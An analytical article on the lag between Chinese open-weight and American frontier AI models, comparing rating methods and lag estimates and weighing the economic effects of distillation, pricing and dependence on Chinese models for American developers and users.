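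CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then on the scale CAISI reports, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(θ − δ)/400)).

The software finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty should succeed half the time. Every extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should have about 14 times V4 Pro's odds on any task. Where V4 Pro succeeds half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93% of the time, and where V4 Pro succeeds one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time. V4 Pro's overall results were closest to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI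 had released in August 2025, and this is why the gap is given as eight months.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, and combines 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

The slope α, which CAISI's version lacks, accounts for how some benchmarks separate similar models more sharply than others. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are equally difficult, at 145.4 points. But a model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Points mean little by themselves, but when Epoch launched the index, it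 found that a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, as measured by METR, an evaluation group.

### From points to months

On Epoch's index, Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158. The frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the five-point gap equals a little over four months of progress. If the frontier rose by 20 points a year, the same gap would equal only three months, so a faster frontier makes a given difference in ability look smaller in months. The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. A four-month lag is about five points when the frontier rises by 14 points a year, but more than nine when it rises by 28.

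Many estimates use past dates instead of this division. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes the day a model's weights became public and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. He uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 64 days earlier. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. A lag measured this way grows by a day each day and then drops at the next such release.

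The two conversions can give different answers. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models since January 2026 had trailed by an average of eight ECI points. At 14 points a year, that would be seven months rather than the four in the title. The difference arises partly because the frontier moves in jumps. Suppose it stands at 150 from August and jumps to 154 in November, and a follower reaches 151 the next April. The follower is five months behind the first model to score at least 151, which appeared in November. If the frontier had instead risen steadily from 150 to 154, it would have passed 151 in late August, and the lag would be more than seven months.

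Small differences in score can also change the estimated lag by weeks. In the scores that Epoch AI published with the May estimate, GPT-5.4 Pro, released on March 5, had 157.7 points, and GPT-5.5, released on April 23, had 158.2. A Chinese model that scored 158 instead of 157.5 would be compared with the April model instead of the March one, which would shorten its lag by seven weeks. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone is far wider than that half point, running from 155.4 to 165.8, so an estimate of "95 days" is much less exact than it looks.

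### The estimates side by side

Several other groups have measured the lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure the time between a closed model first crossing a threshold and an open model doing the same, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. For cybersecurity alone, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar estimate from October. CAISI returned to the subject in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

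| Model | Lag | Estimate from | Date (2026) | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | CAISI | May | 16 benchmarks, some unpublished |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| Best open models since January | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson | May | ECI |
| Best open models | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | *How far behind are open models?* | Spring | 17 benchmarks, each taken separately |
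| GLM-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI | July | 15 benchmarks, one or more unpublished |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months | AISI | July | Cybersecurity only |
| GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI | October | Cybersecurity only |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months at release, 3 by December 3 | Raschka | December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

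Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. This matters little because Chinese companies have made most of the best open-weight models. When *How far behind are open models?* repeated its analysis for Chinese models only, the results were basically the same since July 2024. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 177 days behind, about three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

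### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests affects the measured gap more than the arithmetic does. These are some of the scores, in percent, from CAISI's two evaluations, with GPT-5.4 mini as an example of a small, cheap American model.

| Test | Available to developers? | GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 99 | 97 | 90 |
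| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing reported software bugs) | Yes | 81 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking challenges) | Yes | 71 | 39 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 42 | 44 | 41 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Only in part | 79 | Not reported | 46 | Not reported |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, less than six points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.2 also did much worse on PortBench than the older Claude Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. Similarly, V4 Pro matched two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek chose.

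The pattern is probably due in part to Chinese developers tuning their models to public benchmarks, by training on similar tasks or failing to remove the test questions from their training data. That is the usual explanation, but much of the pattern may come from the difficulty of the tests, because a test can't separate good models when they all score near the top. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, also falls from 73% to 41% between the same two tests, and the Chinese models trail almost as badly on CTF-Archive, which is public, as on PortBench. SPAR Research (2026) also found that developers' self-reported scores run about five percentage points above independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries.

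The 17-benchmark analysis found that Chinese models' lag was almost twice as long on private tests as on public ones. It also speculates that the gap in real work is probably larger still, because the big American companies have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. But some of its private tests may exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI has access to most of the problems in the private benchmark FrontierMath. American developers also receive ARC puzzles through their own APIs during testing, while open models are run on other companies' servers.

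The gap also varies by field. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but open models trailed by about seven months on Epoch AI's test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored less than half as much as the leading American models in joint American and British tests of writing software exploits. Lambert warned in Interconnects that an average can completely hide a dramatically worse result on one test. Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, may do poorly on exploit tests for a different reason. Maier notes that Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write exploits before releasing it.

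Even a good composite score can miss differences that users notice. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say Kimi K3 may score higher than Fable 5 on their own set of agent benchmarks. They still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it. Moonshot, K3's developer, published more modest results. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 but Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

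### Stronger models that are not released

Comparing release dates measures the gap between public products. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. Assuming that Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model, finished training in mid-February 2026, they estimate that Fable was released 114 days later.

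These delays could double the lag. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights 95 days after the first public American model with the same score. If that American model had also waited 114 days for release, its developer had a model that capable nearly seven months before anyone could download K3. But Moonshot must also have finished K3 some time before releasing it, so only the difference between the two waits adds to the lag. If Moonshot waited a month, for example, the lag between the companies' internal models would be about six months instead of three.

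CAISI's July assessment, which included an early version of Mythos called Mythos Preview, shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80.1%, hardly better than GPT-5.5. On a test of exploit development, however, it captured 57.2% of the possible goals, against 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Customers and criminals can use only the models that companies release or fail to protect. The lag behind companies' internal models matters more for American developers' own research, or for a government with early access.

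### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI is less neutral than a university might be, because its tasks include assessing adversaries' AI systems and it describes itself as a key part of the effort to secure American leadership in AI. It also relies partly on a test that it wrote itself and that outsiders cannot inspect. However, it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, and seven of the nine it listed for the model are public, including the hacking challenges, which show one of the widest gaps. A private analysis with no government role estimated a lag of eight to ten months using mostly different unpublished tests.

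The weighting is easier to criticize. In May, CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract-reasoning test it listed. If that test was the whole field, it counted for a fifth of the result, as much as all the mathematics tests combined. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's hacking score from only part of the test. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, and the estimated lag was six months instead of eight. GLM-5.2 is also a newer and better model, so it isn't clear how much of the change came from the different tests.

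Rating models' ability with a single number also requires assuming that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all. That assumption cannot quite hold for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, so the result depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list. The ECI has the same weakness, although its slopes account for some benchmarks separating models better than others.

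Other objections concern how CAISI ran the models. A commenter discussing the 17-benchmark analysis pointed out that CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores differ from the official ones. CAISI's scores are lower for the American models (63% instead of about 69% for Opus 4.6, and 79% instead of 85% for GPT-5.5), so they don't exaggerate the American lead. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reproduced some of the developers' published scores. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used Z.ai's recommended prompt, without which scores fell by 5–10%. But it measured the American models' capabilities with some safeguards switched off, which makes them stronger than the public versions, especially at hacking.

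Eight months is a bad estimate of the gap in school mathematics or routine programming, where V4 Pro was much closer, but the objections do not undermine it for difficult, unfamiliar work.

### Has the lag changed since January 2025?

Whether the gap appears to be shrinking or growing depends heavily on the starting month. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, the widest gap in the online chart. R1 followed in January, and Raschka puts it only 130 days behind. Measured from V3, the gap falls steeply. The 17-benchmark analysis finds that the gap was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert describes R1 as a case of a Chinese company turning to reasoning models faster than many American ones. That makes R1's release an unusually favorable moment from which to judge Chinese progress.

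Comparisons that use the same method throughout are more useful. By Raschka's method, the lag at release fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. AISI found a lag in cybersecurity of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven in July 2026. But Edwards and Emberson found that the lag on the ECI had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took CAISI's May result as a sign that China was losing ground, but CAISI says that the American lead has tended to be roughly eight months.

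SemiAnalysis makes the boldest claim that the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into three eras and say that in each era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. An updated R1 needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview, and Kimi K2.6 needed 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5. But three eras make a very short series, and the result depends on which model is counted as the first in each. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on their tests, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass it. If GPT-5.2 were used instead of Opus 4.5, the lag would have fallen by less than a third from 8.5 months.

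Extrapolating from such trends has already failed once. In June, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026), a partly joking post from an AI company, extended the trend in the shrinking gap on the Artificial Analysis index and predicted that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

A single release can also change perceptions of the gap. Chinese companies released no flagship models for more than two months after K3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new ones. Then K3.1 Pro cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index from 12 points to three, according to ifeng. Willison noted that it scored 55, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5. Within weeks, Claude Fable 5.2 had widened the gap again.

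The lag has shrunk since January 2025 on widely used public tests, but there is no good evidence that it has shrunk on unfamiliar ones. The finding that it has grown on unfamiliar tests predates K3 and K3.1 Pro, so later models may have reversed it. Overall, the trend looks more like a steady lag with large swings than convergence. Epoch AI suggested in April that the lag had stayed roughly constant because the difference in compute had as well, and expected American data-center construction to widen both. Tang Jie, who heads Z.ai, has said the gap may already be widening.

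### What each trend would mean for the threat

If the lag keeps shrinking, American developers will have less time to charge high prices for abilities that nobody else sells. Defenders will also have less time to repair their systems. AISI treats the lag as a warning period before attackers can obtain the same hacking abilities without safeguards. If the lag fell to near zero, Chinese companies could take the lead, and slowing their copying would no longer be enough to keep the United States ahead.

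A steady lag preserves the American lead, and if the frontier speeds up, the same lag leaves Chinese users further behind in ability. But dangerous abilities still spread on a fairly predictable schedule. With a six-month lag, anyone could download a model in October that does what only the best American models could do in April.

A growing lag would weaken the argument that replication threatens American leadership. It would do less to reduce misuse or price competition, because these depend on what a model can do, regardless of its rank. One developer who commented on the 17-benchmark analysis had access to Opus 4.6 but sometimes used a small Chinese model instead, because it automated the boring work and the developer still understood the code. A model that can break into a poorly defended network will still be able to do so after more capable models are released.

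## What American developers lose and American users gain

The lag limits how long an American developer can charge for an ability that nobody else sells. Once a Chinese company offers something similar at half the price, some customers leave and others ask for a discount. The developer loses revenue, but part of it ends up with other Americans.

### The free-rider argument

Most of the cost of a frontier model comes before the first sale, in chips, salaries and failed experiments, and serving one more customer costs far less. A competitor that free-rides on this spending, benefiting without helping to pay, avoids much of the initial cost and can charge little more than the cost of running its model. The original developer must then cut its prices or lose customers, and may never earn back what it spent. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* makes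 this free-rider argument, describing extraction followed by free release as a subsidy to the world's AI users at American developers' expense.

An example with invented numbers shows how the timing works. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and sells for 12 months before its successor replaces it. After running costs, it earns $1 billion a month until a competitor matches it and $0.4 billion a month from then on. If the match comes after L months, the developer's profit in billions of dollars is

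L + 0.4 × (12 − L) − 6 = 0.6L − 1.2.

The developer breaks even if the match comes after two months. Every month sooner costs it $600 million, and every month later earns it the same amount. The result also depends on how many customers stay after the match, so the table includes cases with more and less loyal customers.

| Competitor matches the model after | Profit if earnings fall to $0.7 billion a month | Profit if they fall to $0.4 billion | Profit if they fall to $0.1 billion |
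|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | $2.4 billion | −$1.2 billion | −$4.8 billion |
| 1 month | $2.7 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3.9 billion |
| 2 months | $3.0 billion | $0 | −$3.0 billion |
| 4 months | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion | −$1.2 billion |
| 8 months | $4.8 billion | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Never | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |

Estimates of the real lag range from about two to eight months. With the original numbers, the developer would break even at two months and make $3.6 billion at eight. With loyal customers, it would make money even if a competitor matched its model on the first day.

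The example leaves out market growth and competition among American companies, and both weaken the argument. If an unmatched model would earn $1 billion in its first month and the market grows by 10% a month, a developer whose model is matched after two months makes a profit of $3.8 billion instead of nothing. Now suppose there is no growth, but an American rival matches the model after one month and cuts its earnings to $0.7 billion a month, and a Chinese company follows two months later and cuts them to $0.4 billion. The developer breaks even, whereas without the Chinese company it would have made $2.7 billion. If the Chinese company had been the only competitor, its arrival would have cost the developer $5.4 billion. A Chinese follower therefore makes less difference the closer American companies are to one another.

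A developer that has already spent the $6 billion will keep selling as long as sales cover its running costs. The danger is that investors won't fund the next model if they expect rivals to match it early too. If the free-rider problem were already severe, we would expect falling margins and reluctant investors.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic is the obvious company to check because it depends on selling closed models, says Chinese companies have copied them on a large scale, and had to publish its accounts before going public in November 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported these figures.

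| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin (without stock-based pay and charitable charges) | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold from $1.4 billion a year earlier, so copying has not stopped the company from selling its models. But its growth slowed sharply in the quarter when Kimi K3 came out, and it went from a profit to a loss.

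Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing power it had bought under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and also cited a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Prices had little to do with the loss. Price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have prompted these reductions and discounts, but does not say whether the competitors were Chinese or American. The $600 million also excludes revenue lost from customers who switched to a cheaper model.

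Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains the slower growth without mentioning China. He writes that OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, that users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and that customers had concerns about data retention with Fable, and he cites claims that AI use falls in the summer. This is one commentator's reading rather than a survey of departing customers, but it fits the example in which an American rival arrives first.

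Investors have been willing to fund American developers so far. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. On November 19, investors bought about $81 billion of its shares, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's last valuation at $852 billion in June. These investors knew about Chinese models, and many of them bought after K3's release.

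But much of their spending is still to come. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year, so Anthropic can meet its commitments only if revenue keeps growing fast. A fall in prices that it could easily absorb today would be much more serious once it has built data centers on the assumption that prices would hold.

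Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October to offer its shares. According to Zhou's summary in *The China Clause* (2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that distillation and other copying could make its products less distinctive and let competitors launch cheaper ones. The warning is weak evidence about the size of the problem, because companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic also warns that the U.S. government could again restrict its models, as it did in June, when Fable 5 was off the market for about 19 days. At the hypothetical $1 billion a month, losing 19 days of sales would cost about as much as a Chinese competitor arriving a month sooner.

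### How many customers leave

The example depends heavily on what happens after a competitor catches up. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a research note for investors, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to 12 months, but that the cost of switching suppliers does not fade in the same way. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, has 54% of corporate AI coding by PitchBook's estimate, and companies have connected it to the automated systems that test and release their software and to their regulatory compliance procedures. Replacing the model means checking those connections again, so a large company may stay with Claude long after a cheaper model has matched it. PitchBook adds that this deep integration is also a concentration risk, because so much of Anthropic's business depends on coding.

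Individuals and small companies can move much faster. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, switched to Kimi K3 for many of his daily tasks within days of its release, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). He was already using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 for his calendar and email. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said it was moving to Chinese models to save money. These are only a few cases, and the people in them may be unusually willing to try new software, but they suggest that Anthropic is likely to lose routine work before it loses deeply integrated corporate accounts.

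Chinese suppliers also have limited capacity. K3 was so popular that Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions for a time. An American cloud company can avoid this limit by running the downloaded weights on its own chips, so releasing the weights puts more pressure on American prices than Moonshot's own service could.

### Chinese competition and cheap American models

Curt Meinhold, an American technology executive, told reporters that more than 90% of people don't need Fable or Mythos, only "something good enough". He contrasted paying a handful of cents per million output tokens with $30 to $50. That comparison makes the saving look larger than it is. If Meinhold doesn't need a frontier model, a cheap American one might also be good enough. His gain from a Chinese model is the difference between its price and the price of the next-best alternative that would satisfy him.

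CAISI made this kind of comparison when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. It found only one American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, that was about as good on public benchmarks and did not cost much more per token. It then compared what the two models cost on tasks that both had solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

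The range is this wide partly because the two developers price reading and writing differently.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Input the model has recently processed (cached) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Reading 100,000 new tokens and writing 10,000 costs 21 cents with V4 Pro and 12 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If the input is already cached, the same job costs 3.6 cents with V4 Pro and 5.3 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. Agents reread much of the same text at every step, so the cost of running them depends heavily on cached prices. Models also use different numbers of tokens to solve the same problem, which is why CAISI compared the cost of whole tasks. The comparison covers only one pair of models at spring 2026 prices, but it shows that a Chinese model does not always cost less than an American one of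 similar ability.

Since then, American companies have cut prices further at the low end. Artificial Analysis reported in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026) that Ember cost about a fiftieth as much per task as Meta's stronger Muse Wonder, which scored 44 on the same index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 55. Ember therefore competes for simple, high-volume work and is not a cheap substitute for Kimi on harder tasks. For those, an American customer without Kimi would have to pay for an expensive closed model or accept a weaker one.

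Comparing discounts by type of work could help separate Chinese from American price pressure. Competition from either country could explain discounts on simple work, since both have cheap models that can do it. Discounts on work that Kimi can do but cheap American models cannot are more likely to be a response to Chinese competition, unless OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are undercutting one another. Anthropic has not published its discounts by type of work. Neither Ember nor K3.1 Pro can explain the third-quarter reductions, because both came out after the quarter ended. K3 and GLM-5.2 could have contributed, as could GPT-5.4 mini and OpenAI's larger models.

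### American products built on Chinese models

AI was already a fast-growing business expense when *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (Ruwitch, 2026) described companies switching to Chinese models. Agents make token prices matter more because they may call a model hundreds of times to finish one assignment. An extra dollar per call hardly matters to someone who asks ten questions a day, but it can determine whether an agent product makes money.

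Besides cheap tokens, Chinese open models give American companies weights they can adapt, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, and run inside their own networks. Most American AI startups seem to use Chinese open weights somewhere in their products, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. The venture capital firm offers this as an impression rather than a count.

The American company that sells such a product keeps the profit. If a startup pays an American cloud company $1 million a year to run a downloaded model and sells the service for $5 million, the Chinese developer may receive nothing. The Americans are then the free riders, collecting revenue from a model that Moonshot or Alibaba paid to train. This helps explain why Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before releasing the weights, and why Chinese developers might one day stop releasing theirs.

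### Teachers for American models

American developers also use Chinese models to train their own. Sequoia Capital reports that Thinking Machines, an AI startup, pretrained its Inkling model independently, then used answers from Kimi K2.5 to start post-training. According to Lambert's *The distillation panic* in Interconnects, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and Olmo was trained using a mixture of open and closed models.

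The law and the providers' contracts make Chinese models attractive as teachers. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, while a Chinese open-weight license may allow it. Sequoia points out that Chinese companies allegedly extract abilities from American models without permission and put them into models that anyone can download, and that American developers then learn from those models legally. An American startup that cannot legally learn from Claude may therefore be learning from it indirectly, through Kimi.

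Sequoia probably overstates how firmly these contracts bind developers. Lambert says that providers have largely not enforced the prohibition, and he recalls only one prominent case of a company losing access before the recent Chinese cases. When asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk answered, "Partly." Small American developers have very likely done the same. A Chinese teacher model offers them legal safety, but they could get the same ability in other ways. That safety is worth more to a large public company such as Nvidia, which has more to lose from a lawsuit.

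The value of this gain also depends on American developers' policies. Sequoia proposes that they sell training rights to verified American and allied companies, perhaps for models somewhat behind the frontier and without the most dangerous biological and cyber skills. If Anthropic did this, Thinking Machines would need Kimi less, and Anthropic would receive some of the money it now loses. But it would also help potential competitors, which is presumably why it forbids the practice.

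### Methods and research

Americans gain from Chinese research papers as well as Chinese models. Before DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024, a common method of reinforcement learning for language models involved training a second network, sometimes as large as the model itself, to predict how well each answer would score. GRPO needs no second network, which saves memory and removes a difficult part of the training. Ai2, the American nonprofit that develops Olmo, trained Olmo 3 with a modified version of GRPO, and Nvidia has used GRPO for Nemotron. American developers would probably have found something similar eventually, so their gain, like China's gain from copying, is partly the months they saved.

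Scientists use Chinese models both as tools and as objects of study. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) measures this use by searching the full text of about 21 million articles for the names of language models. Software then separated studies that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

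Papers that used only one family of models are the most informative, because their authors had to choose. Dunivin sorted these papers by whether the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution or had a Chinese name, and adjusted for research field. Among papers with neither link to China, the share using a Chinese open-weight model rose from 0.3% in 2023 to 9.2% in the first half of 2026. Among papers from Chinese institutions, it reached 37.1%. Papers without a link to China come from many countries, so the American figure could be higher or lower than 9.2%.

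In the same group, 18.5% chose an open-weight model from somewhere other than China, about twice as many as chose a Chinese one. Many researchers outside China therefore already have an alternative that suits them. Lambert is more pessimistic, warning that losing nearly all the Chinese models could make Western academics and smaller companies that build on open models permanently irrelevant, because replacements would take at least six months to build and gain users.

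Dunivin's figures support Lambert better for research on AI itself. In 2026, 62.1% of all papers that used several families of models included Alibaba's Qwen, and 64.6% included GPT. These papers often compare models, so researchers can't simply substitute one for another. Studying how current open models behave requires access to the best ones, most of which are Chinese. Lambert also has an interest here, since he helped build Olmo with the aid of such models.

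### Huang, Gurley and open markets

Jensen Huang said in July that American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models where they beat American models on price, as Fedasiuk reports. The investor Bill Gurley argued in the Washington Post that treating open models as a danger to be licensed and contained would violate the free-market principles behind American innovation. On this view, companies that lose customers to a better bargain should cut costs or improve their products, without government protection.

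Huang and Gurley both have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Gurley invests in startups, which generally benefit when the models they build on become cheaper. But Nvidia could also lose business, because frontier developers buy huge amounts of computing power and would eventually order less if they could not recover their costs. Huang may believe that wider use of AI will more than make up for this.

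Their argument about price is persuasive, but it doesn't fully address fraud. Competition helps customers because companies have to find better or cheaper ways to serve them, as DeepSeek did with its architecture and training methods. A company that obtains a rival's answers through thousands of false accounts has partly avoided the work that competition should reward. Still, banning the model would penalize American customers for the misconduct, even where distillation contributed little to what they were buying.

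Dario Amodei accepts much of what Huang says about users. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. Economists use the term for something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily charge for, so markets tend to produce too little of it. Downloadable models fit this description well. Many users can benefit from them, but a private developer may struggle to pay for the training.

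The signatures on *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July letter that Huang led, are harder to interpret. Google and OpenAI signed it, although they rely on closed models as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Signing would be strange if they regarded open weights as a serious threat to their income. But both companies have released smaller open-weight models, and the letter accepts legal action against unlawful extraction. The signatories also point out that open-source software now supports most of the internet, and that companies contributed to it because they could earn money from hardware, services and advertising around it. Google and Nvidia likewise have other products to sell, but Anthropic has far fewer, so free models threaten it more.

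### If the Chinese models stop coming

If Chinese developers stopped releasing their models, American users of downloaded weights would lose these gains only gradually, as competitors adopted better models. The comparison with Huawei's telecom equipment is imperfect because a downloaded model needs no spare parts. But it does eventually need replacing, and Sequoia warns that American companies have come to rely on each new Qwen, Kimi, GLM or DeepSeek as a base model and a teacher model.

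In December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about three months further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one. If Chinese releases stopped and American ones continued at the same pace, American users of open models would have to use models about three months further behind, and might have to pay more for them. The setback could be greater, because developers such as Nvidia would lose the Chinese teacher models that help them keep that pace. It could also be smaller, because companies that had relied on Chinese models would have a reason to pay for American ones.

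Beijing is drafting rules that could have this effect. On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's Commerce Ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

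Under these terms Beijing would not try to recall models that Americans have already downloaded, but it would gain more control over future ones, because officials can delay or refuse even a simplified license. Because APIs would be exempt, Beijing could hold back the weights of a strong new model while letting the developer sell access to it. Foreign customers would then lose the independence that downloaded weights give them. The proposal had not stopped releases by early November, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro.

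Chinese developers might also close their models without instruction from the government. Giving away weights attracts users and builds a reputation, which is most valuable to a company that is behind. A company that had caught up could earn more by keeping its best model to itself. American users would then lose their cheap models just when China posed the greatest commercial threat.

For one company, the possible cost of dependence is often small next to the savings. Suppose a startup saves $120,000 a year by using a Chinese model, and would have to spend $200,000 to replace it if new versions stopped coming. If there is a 10% chance of this each year, the expected cost is $20,000 a year. The startup can expect to save money with the Chinese model unless the chance is above 60%. But this calculation leaves out what happens if thousands of companies have to switch in the same month, when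 replacements would be scarce and expensive. Each company may be making a sensible choice while the country as a whole becomes too dependent. Building products that can easily switch models reduces this risk, as does having at least one good American open-weight model.

### Toward a net figure

The losses and gains are hard to add up because they are recorded in different places, if at all. Just Security gives no dollar figure for what free riding costs American developers, and Sequoia gives none for what American companies gain from Chinese models. Anthropic's $600 million in price reductions is one of the few relevant amounts, and it shows how much a company's loss can differ from the country's.

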